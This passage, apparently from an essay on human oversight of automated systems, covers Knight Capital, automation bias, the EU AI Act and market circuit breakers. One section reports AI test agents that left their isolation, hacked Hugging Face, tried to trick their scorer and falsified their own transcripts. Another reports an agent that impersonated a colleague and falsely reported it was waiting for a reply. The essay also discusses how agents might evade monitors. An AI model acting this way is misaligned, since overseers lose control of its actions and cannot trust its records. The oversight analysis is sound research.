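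The inequality for real-time opacity includes only the diagnosis needed for the choice. Knight could have disconnected all its systems from the market without any diagnosis, but this would have been a drastic step for a firm that handled a tenth of US share trading. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) explains that market makers also have to stay in the market unless there is a major error. Disconnecting only SMARS, which accounted for about one percent of US share trading, would have been much less disruptive, but the staff first had to trace the orders to it.

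Even a shutdown looks cheap compared with the losses. Knight's revenue of $289 million in a quarter with 63 trading days works out to about $4.6 million a day, and the fault lost that much every 27 seconds on average. A shutdown might also have driven customers away or led to penalties, but those costs would have had to be enormous to justify waiting.

The staff didn't have this comparison at 9:35. PMON was unreliable that morning, and nobody could know what the unwanted shares would sell for. But the staff knew that an account meant for small leftover positions was filling with large ones, and that the exchange was asking about strange prices. That was probably enough to justify disconnecting everything within ten minutes, even though the cause was unknown. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

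### Opacity or negligence

The SEC treated the case as a failure of controls and fined Knight $12 million. It found that a simple second check in July could have revealed the missed server, and that a test in 2005 could have shown that Power Peg no longer counted shares. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Because these are ordinary precautions, the case supports Newman's view that opacity in software comes from how people build and maintain it.

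Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend test, one of its trading desks mistakenly used the test data to produce real price quotes on Monday morning, which caused the earlier loss of nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but it did not broadly consider whether other systems might send erroneous orders for other reasons.

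An engineer writing on the blog Kitchen Soap objects to using the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. The engineer argues that a regulator compares what a firm did with what the rules required, which produces a list of things people failed to do but doesn't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. The engineer also suspects that people judge controls by their results. Knight's controls would have seemed adequate the day before the accident, and few people would call the firm reckless if it had lost only $1,000.

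This objection is strong for the emails and the attempted repair. The SEC does not say how many similar emails the staff received on ordinary days, so we can't tell how much these 97 stood out. The objection is weaker for the missing automatic limit. An SEC rule already required firms like Knight to prevent orders that exceeded set capital limits, and anyone checking PMON on 31 July could have seen that it had no way to stop orders.

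Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, recommend the practices of high-reliability organizations, partly to avoid collapses like Knight's. They drew on 189 interviews with market participants and on fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London trading firm that had widely adopted such practices. Tyler Capital still had incidents that its procedures did not fully anticipate. This suggests that even a well-run firm will face some unexpected faults, but firms are still responsible for faults that a second technician could have caught.

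Knight's staff removed working code while trying to stop the losses because they did not know which code was working and could not find out quickly enough. Negligence explains how the fault reached the market and why the staff had such poor tools for dealing with it, but it does not explain why they removed the working code.

The two readings are compatible, because real-time opacity is defined by the instruments the operators had, whether or not the firm should have provided better ones. They conflict only over whether the staff on duty already knew enough to disconnect. If they did, they could tell what to do without knowing the cause, and the long delay was a failure to decide. The public evidence suggests this, but it includes no detailed account from the people present of what they believed or who had the authority to take Knight out of the market.

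## What human oversight requires

Knight's staff could probably have shut down the faulty router, but for most of 45 minutes they did not know which program to stop. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on people in a similar position. These laws call for human oversight, in which a person monitors a system and can correct or stop it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

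- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation, including which action would reduce the risk and when to take it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Someone too tired to concentrate may be unable to.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

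Epistemic access requires only that the overseer know enough to achieve her purpose, which may just mean knowing whether to use an off switch.

Real-time opacity prevents epistemic access but leaves the other three conditions intact. By definition, the operator still has time to act, so she has causal power. She may also be alert and well-intentioned, as the two people at the trading firm were. Like Wiener's patient with ataxia, she can act but lacks the information to guide her actions.

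Sterz and colleagues note that, in extreme cases, time pressure can also remove causal power, for example if the option to override an output lasts only a split second. Better information would not help then, because the fault is too fast for a person to stop.

### A framework with more than one time scale

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on these conditions. They divide oversight into monitoring, which supplies the knowledge, and intervention, which uses the causal power. Each has preconditions, and the afternoon of the frozen price feed shows how they can fail separately:

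| Precondition | What the overseer needs | At the trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Relevant signs that arrive in time | Missing: the screen did not show that the feed had frozen |
| Information detection | To notice the signs | Met for the losses and the fast selling |
| Information interpretation | To work out what the signs mean | Not met: four explanations fitted |
| Oversight capability | Authority, skill, willingness and a grasp of the situation | Partly met: they did not grasp the situation |
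| Intervention feasibility | An action that is available and suits the situation | Met: the off switch worked |

This list is more useful to a designer than the single condition of epistemic access, because it helps her find where knowledge is missing. But Gaube and colleagues include a correct understanding of the situation in the capability to intervene, so an operator who doesn't know what is happening fails both parts of their framework. Sterz and colleagues separate the power to act from the knowledge of what to do, which makes it easier to describe an operator who has a working switch but doesn't know whether to press it.

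The 2026 framework also distinguishes three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct an AI system's report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a developer might notice errors building up over many patients and retrain the system. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Real-time opacity prevents operators from correcting a particular fault in time, but people in the other two layers can still use the records afterwards, as the trading firm's engineer did.

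### How well people watch and check

People can fail to use information even when all of it is available. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this after the British air force found that radar operators missed signals during long watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved one small step each second around a blank dial. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 percent of these jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second. After that, their performance declined only slightly.

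Anyone looking carefully could have seen the double jump, so missing it was not real-time opacity in the strict sense. But most people get worse at this kind of watching after half an hour, so the decline is hardly a personal failing. A firm that asks one person to watch a quiet screen for eight hours should estimate her detection time from her performance in the sixth hour rather than the first ten minutes.

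Reliable automation creates another problem, automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) with 80 students on a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

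Professionals are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. The radiologists could see each image, so they had the information needed to disagree.

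Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. This is a problem for oversight because companies often install AI where it outperforms people, as Bainbridge pointed out about earlier automation. However, these experiments mostly measured average performance, and an overseer who makes the average slightly worse may still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster.

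Some overseers do catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline. A technical fault had made the screening tool display some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and other records, so they could judge a case without the score. The two people at the trading firm had no second source that would have shown them the feed was frozen.

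### Green's objection

Ben Green thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do many of the oversight tasks the policies prescribe. The policies can still make a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable, because a person appears to have the final say. Without such a policy, an agency might have to show that the algorithm is good enough to use.

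He wants institutions to take on more of the burden. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its overseers can do what the agency expects of them. The public should then be able to review that justification. The blind test described earlier, in which operators judge recordings of good and bad afternoons under a time limit, would be one way to get evidence about the overseers.

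Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, and that critics should work out what makes oversight effective before dismissing it. They point to the hotline study and to methods that give people a more manageable task. In one method, a program proposes a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The program proceeds alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. This method improved accuracy in experiments on certain tasks. But the probability is guaranteed only on average, over cases like those used to set up the method, so the guarantee may fail for a new kind of fault.

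These successes do not refute Green, who asks for evidence about each use rather than a ban on overseers. His claim about legitimacy needs more support, because a survey of what policies require can't show that agencies would have rejected the same algorithms without an oversight rule. If agencies would have used them anyway, even an overseer who catches one error in four is an improvement, provided she introduces fewer errors than she catches.

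### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 14 gives the purpose as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
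- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The list covers both causal power and epistemic access, but Sterz and colleagues observe that it is much more specific about the stop button than about understanding. Checking whether an overseer will understand an unfamiliar malfunction is harder than checking whether a button works, and the article doesn't say how quickly she must understand it. A company could therefore install everything an overseer needs to stop a system without giving her a good way to tell when to stop it.

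A court could still find that such a company had broken the law, because the article requires effective oversight, and what operators learn after the harm cannot help them prevent it. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list mentions the system's output but not its input. This omission would have been serious for the trading firm, whose program applied the right rule to a bad input.

The Act's high-risk uses include certain safety components in electricity supply, but not share trading. Its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Courts have therefore not yet had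 to decide how much an overseer must know or how soon.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses other software to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from the internet and one another.

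OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives most of this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert during an earlier test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents start a new unauthorised message board |
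| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Unusual activity inside OpenAI triggers an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and begins containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' involvement |

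OpenAI learned of its agents' role nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. When it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did not know that its agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

OpenAI had the power to stop the tests, and did so soon after it investigated the alert of 19 July. If the harm is the break-in and the fault began with the new message board, about two and a half days passed between them, and detection alone took longer than that.

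In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by the end of 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack. That is roughly nine messages or files a minute, day and night. Two of the researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

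But nobody needed to read them all. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, so a single message between them would have shown that something was wrong. One of its teams had already seen agents using an earlier message board in late May, and the staff who investigated the June alert saw one too. Yet according to OpenAI, the board's existence and significance were not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

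This makes the case look more like Knight Capital than the Flash Crash. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also tested some of the records with the automated review it uses for its public products, and found that the review would have flagged many dangerous actions. The people on duty may not have been able to know in time with the tools they had, but the company already had better ones.

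Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Press reports had commonly described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The finding is based on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which investigators could examine in far more detail than the intentions of traders in 2010.

But about 7 percent of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts were also missing some activity, and the investigators had to reconstruct when individual actions happened. Records in the earlier cases were incomplete or scattered, but here the system under investigation had also altered some of them. Tracing its actions reliably therefore requires records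 that it cannot change.

Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation, so the explanation of why OpenAI found out so late comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Monitors that watch for the operator

If people are too slow or too easily distracted, another program could watch the system. Wood and Rebera (2026) accept that this is sometimes appropriate in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. A monitoring program can read every record as it arrives and does not get tired, so it can make *T*₁, the time to detect trouble, very short.

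*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this would help. It examines 95 runs in which groups of AI agents failed at a task. The original error occurred a median of 18 percent of the way through the run, and its visible result appeared after a median of another 67 percent. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence.

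Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported that it was waiting for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. A separate program that compared the message's recipient with the task could have caught this almost immediately. Wang and colleagues found that independent judges reading the unused evidence could have caught many of the failures in their sample.

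These figures are limited because an AI model did the classification and all the runs had failed. Successful runs may also contain plenty of apparently contradictory evidence, in which case a monitor that reacted to it would raise many false alarms. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99 percent of harmful runs but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In 100,000 runs, it would raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in eleven would be real. OpenAI's test of its automated review used records from a known attack, so it also can't show how often the review would interrupt harmless work.

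After an alarm, the operator must still diagnose the problem and choose a response. In Wang and colleagues' sample, something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, but the test continued.

### Who monitors the monitor?

If the monitor is itself a learned model, its operator may not be able to tell why it raised an alarm or, worse, why it did not raise one. She could add another model to check the first, but that model may be just as opaque. Schliesser illustrated this problem with Rousseau's ruler, who appoints officials and then has to watch them.

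Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do much of the analysis for their investigation because the records were far too long for three people to read in six days. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

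Adding monitors helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of faults independently, only 1 percent will get past both. If they miss the same 10 percent, the second monitor adds nothing. Two copies of one model are likely to miss mostly the same faults.

The regress can end, because testing can justify relying on a monitor, as it can with a smoke alarm. A firm could insert known faults into test records and count how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 100 out of 100, the firm can be about 95 percent confident that it misses no more than 3 percent of faults like those in the test.

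A new fault may not be like those in the test, and agents that try to fool a scorer might also learn to avoid a monitor. The evidence is stronger when the monitor checks something simple in records the agents cannot alter, such as whether two supposedly isolated agents have exchanged a message. Such a check can also trigger an automatic limit, so a person does not have to respond in time.

Wood and Rebera argue that people should keep a role because they can recognise morally important features of a situation that nobody can reduce to rules. They add that if anyone could, programmers would probably have built these abilities into the machines already. This argument is weak against learned models, which can pick up patterns nobody has written down. But even if human judgement is irreplaceable, it takes time. A person can use it when deciding whether to deploy a system and what its monitor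 should look for, but not during a fault that lasts a second.

### Blame for what nobody could know in time

The conditions for effective oversight also bear on responsibility. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An operator facing real-time opacity lacks epistemic access, so on this view she is not to blame for failing to choose the right action. The fact that she had an off switch does not excuse her employer either.

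An operator may still be to blame for her own ignorance if she skipped her training or ignored a clear warning light. She may also know enough to take a precaution without a diagnosis. Knight's staff, for example, could have disconnected everything, and perhaps knew enough to do so. Whether an operator is to blame for not taking a precaution depends partly on her authority and on what she could expect if she turned out to be wrong. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who have to justify every override may avoid overriding the system at all.

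In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame can fall on an operator who had limited control over the technology. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation while the operator takes the blame.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had less than four and a half minutes before the aircraft hit the water. One of them kept pulling the nose up, which caused the wings to lose lift. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the system to accept, and came back when the nose dropped, so the right action seemed to make things worse. Investigators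 could explain this sequence only after search teams recovered the flight recorders nearly two years later.

The pilots made serious mistakes, including not lowering the nose, and Elish's argument is compatible with that. But other people had designed the warning, chosen the sensors and decided how much practice pilots got at flying by hand at high altitude. Those people had years to think about what a crew would understand if the automation suddenly stopped.

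The best reason for moving some of the blame from operators to those who design or deploy a system is that designers and deployers could understand the problem earlier, while there was still time to act on it. They could have added an instrument, slowed the system down or decided not to use it. They don't need to have foreseen the exact fault. It can be enough that they knew, or should have known, that operators would have too little time or information to deal with faults of that kind.

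Theories of "meaningful human control", which began in debates about autonomous weapons, support this view. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, cite a definition that requires people to be able to make informed choices within an adequate time. They trace the philosophical version to Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who require that an outcome be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it. A complete log does not by itself meet this requirement, because it may show every step that led to the harm without identifying anyone who was in a position to understand the risk.

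In the Hugging Face case, blaming the on-call staff who let the June test continue would overlook OpenAI's failures as an organisation. The staff had some information, and their advice turned out badly. But OpenAI had chosen to test highly capable agents without the automated review it used in its products, and what one team knew had not reached the leaders who needed it. The organisation had weeks to correct both problems.

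Investigators may trace a harm through every firm's records without finding anyone who deserves the blame for all of it. In the Flash Crash, the firms that withdrew from the market each made a sensible choice with the information they had, and no one had deployed the market as a whole. Regulators and exchanges could have set better rules beforehand, so they may share some responsibility, unless they could not reasonably have foreseen the danger either.

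## Safeguards that work without understanding the fault

Regulators who cannot foresee a particular crash can still limit its damage, because preventing harm often takes less knowledge than explaining it. A fuse cuts off the current when too much flows through it, whether the cause is a worn cable or too many heaters. An electrician needs to know the cause only to repair the circuit.

An operator can reason in a similar way. Let *p* be the chance that a system has a serious fault, given what the operator can see. Let *C* be the cost of stopping the system needlessly and *H* the extra harm from leaving a real fault running. On average, stopping is the better choice when

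*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Suppose a needless stop would have cost the trading firm $50,000, and the frozen feed would have cost it a further $4.95 million. The two people should have switched the program off as soon as they thought a serious fault was more than 1 percent likely, even without knowing which fault it was. If a needless stop would have cost as much as the fault, they would have had to think a fault more likely than not before stopping, and so would have had to compare explanations again.

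### When to stop and when to keep going

Bainbridge thought that companies had given the people who watch automatic systems an impossible task, but she also proposed remedies. They depend on how quickly the process can fail and whether anyone can safely stop it:

| Situation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can wait several minutes | Let the operator work out what is happening and shut it down by hand |
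| There is less time, but engineers understand the possible failures | Train the operator until the response is automatic, and let machines do what she has no time for |
| Failure takes seconds and gives no warning | Install a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs |
| No reliable response is possible, and the harm would be unacceptable | Do not build the process |

Her example of a process that can fail within seconds is a pressurised water reactor. An aircraft, by contrast, cannot be shut down in flight, so the crew or the autopilot has to stabilise it.

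These safeguards still require engineers to understand the system in advance. Trained responses work only if engineers understand the failures well enough to cover every kind, and an automatic shutdown works only if someone has worked out which state is safe and which measurement warns of danger. But engineers can spend months on this, while an operator may have only seconds once a fault occurs.

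The last remedy is available only to someone who can decide whether the system should exist. A company can choose not to build a reactor, but nobody chose to build the stock market in its present form. Regulators can at most forbid particular practices, as the SEC did with stub quotes after the Flash Crash.

Bainbridge also considered slowing the machine down. If a person has to check a computer's individual decisions, she wrote, the computer must make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace how the computer reached it. The delay may be acceptable in a chemical plant. But a market maker that changed its prices only as fast as a person could check them would keep trading with faster firms at stale prices, so it could hardly slow down unless those firms did too.

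### Limits on orders, prices and whole markets

Markets mostly rely on automatic limits. In the United States, the first limits applied to an order are those required by the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, brokers with market access must have controls for erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. A program can compare an order with a limit in far less than a millisecond, and the comparison does not require knowing why the order is too large. Knight had a limit but had not connected it to a system that could block orders.

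The next safeguard, called limit up-limit down, keeps trades in each share within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band is 5 percent either way for those in the main large-company indexes and 10 percent for most others. It is wider for cheaper shares and, in many cases, during the last 25 minutes of trading. If the best offer to sell stays at the lower limit for 15 seconds, or the best bid stays at the upper one, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

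A market-wide circuit breaker halts all US share trading when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Length of the halt |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | 15 minutes, at most once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13 percent | 15 minutes, with the same restrictions |
| 20 percent | The rest of the day |

European Union rules also require safeguards inside firms that use trading algorithms. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires each firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders on any or all markets. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. If an algorithm has repeated the same strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until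 a designated member of staff switches it back on.

These duties shorten different parts of the operator's work. The kill function reduces *T*₄, the time to act, while the rule about identifying the source of each order reduces *T*₂, the time to diagnose the fault. Knight's staff spent much of their 45 minutes looking for that source. The five-second deadline applies only to the alert, not to the operator's response. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost $850,000 in five seconds. A kill function leaves completed trades in place, so a firm that uses it may still own billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

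### 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, the price bands worked as designed, but the pauses they caused made it harder to tell what many funds were worth. Share prices had fallen in Asia overnight. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the S&P 500 fund SPY was down more than 5 percent before US exchanges opened at 9:30 a.m. E-mini futures had fallen 5 percent, the most their own limit allowed, so their price could not show how much lower traders thought the market should be.

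On August 24, nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds failed to start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* attributes this to safeguards against catastrophic selling. The funds were already trading, and their prices fell rapidly.

Suppose a fund was worth $100 a share on Friday. On Monday morning, half its holdings have opened 6 percent lower, and the other half have not opened. The fund is worth $97 if those remaining shares open unchanged, $94 if they also fall 6 percent, and $91 if they fall 12 percent. An arbitrageur who sees the fund trading at $92 cannot tell whether it is cheap. Even if she is confident that it is, she cannot yet sell the unopened shares to protect herself, so she may wait. With fewer buyers, the fund's price falls further and reaches the edge of its band.

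The falls set off 1,278 trading halts, each of which removed a price that traders might have used to value something else. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that exchange-traded funds accounted for more than 1,000 of that day's halts, or about 85 percent. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents fund companies, counted more than 1,300 halts and noted that some came within a minute of a security opening or reopening.

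The halts may have been more a symptom than a cause. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses in funds came from a jump in trading volume together with a withdrawal of liquidity. Funds that usually moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. But the safeguards may still be partly to blame, because missing share prices give market makers good reason to withdraw.

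### The four halts of March 2020

Before the coronavirus pandemic, the market-wide circuit breaker had halted trading on only one day, in October 1997. It then halted trading four times in ten days. The times and prices below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and several large trading firms produced at the SEC's request.

| Date in 2020 | Start of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
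|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halts stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. Futures trading stopped about a minute later each time, because staff at CME halted it by hand after hearing about the halt on a conference call. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps.

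The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices became steadier after reopening. But the group's exchanges and firms were judging a rule they had helped to run, and prices might have become steadier without the halts.

More detailed studies of individual shares give the halts some support. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility and the gap between bids and asks increased immediately after trading resumed, but that people bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group with an interest in the result, found that selling pressure eased after the halts.

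The economist Hui Chen is more doubtful. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as it approached the limit, and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts. A 15-minute halt does not remove a real reason for shares to be worth less, such as a pandemic.

A safeguard can act without a diagnosis, but whether it helps may still depend on the cause. A pause is more likely to help when prices have fallen because of a mistake or a temporary shortage of buyers. The five-second pause in E-mini trading during the Flash Crash may have helped for this reason. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which mistaken orders pushed a share's price down. Price limits and trading halts prevented the fall about equally well if they allowed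 the same price range over the same period. However, real prices often fall for other reasons, according to the study.

### Whether a limit speeds up selling

A halt can also affect prices before it happens. Suppose an investor plans to sell shares this afternoon, and the index has fallen 6.5 percent. If she waits, a halt may prevent her from selling for 15 minutes while the news gets worse, so she sells now. If enough people do this, they cause the halt they were trying to avoid. Economists call this the magnet effect.

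*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect by comparing a market that has a circuit breaker with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. In the model, investors near the threshold become less willing to hold shares they might be unable to sell, so prices have to fall further to attract buyers. The paper also reports that in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, volatility and trading increased as the index approached a threshold, as the model predicted. This pattern is only suggestive, because a market near its threshold has already fallen a long way, and large falls tend to make trading more volatile with or without a breaker.

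In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 percent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 percent. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, anyone who could not sell before the first halt had good reason to sell quickly after it, before the market closed. The breaker halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

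The WFE study, however, found that traders in March 2020 tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found the opposite of a magnet effect as individual Chinese shares approached their daily limits, especially the lower one.

The MWCB Working Group also rejected the magnet effect for the 7 and 13 percent thresholds. It pointed out that the index kept falling after each halt in March 2020, so 7 percent did not seem to be where prices were heading. But the magnet effect concerns how quickly prices reach the threshold, and their movement after reopening is weak evidence of that. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought the falls had appeared to accelerate towards the threshold. On 16 March, the index crossed the threshold within about a second of the opening, so there was hardly any approach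 to study. Four halts during one crisis are too few to establish whether the effect is real. It probably depends on how close the threshold is to the fall on an ordinary bad day, and how long investors expect to be unable to trade.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London mistyped an order, and several automatic limits stopped only part of it. The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the basket's value. At more than $7,600 a unit, the order came to $444 billion.

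A missing data feed hid the mistake. The program could not find the price of a unit and used −1 instead, so the box the trader checked showed −58,000,000, as the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other boxes showed the true value. The warning for baskets over $100 million also lacked the price, so it showed only a message that the program could not find the value.

At 8:56 a.m., a window opened with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the program did not require the trader to read the rest. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the regulator that supervises large banks and investment firms, adds that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The trader overrode the other 646 together, then clicked "OK" on a final window that valued the remaining orders at about $196 billion.

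| What happened | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Automatic blocks stopped | $255 billion |
| The trading algorithm received | $189 billion |
| The algorithm's controls suspended | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The blocks stopped more than half of the basket without detecting that the trader had used the wrong box. They let the rest through because the main limit was $2 billion for each share in the basket, and no hard limit applied to the total. Citigroup's New York desk had had a limit on the total since May 2013. The same limit in London, at its 2022 level of $4 billion, would have stopped the whole basket.

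The algorithm then prevented much greater harm, although nobody had designed it to guard against typing mistakes. It split the orders into small pieces to sell over the whole day, so it sold less than 1 percent of the total in almost 14 minutes. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The people watching the trades did not catch the mistake. The usual monitoring staff were on leave, and the desk covering for them did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering staff called other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling, but didn't at first connect the fall with their own firm. Another team, whose system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

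The trader noticed at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing short position instead of the expected long one. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30.

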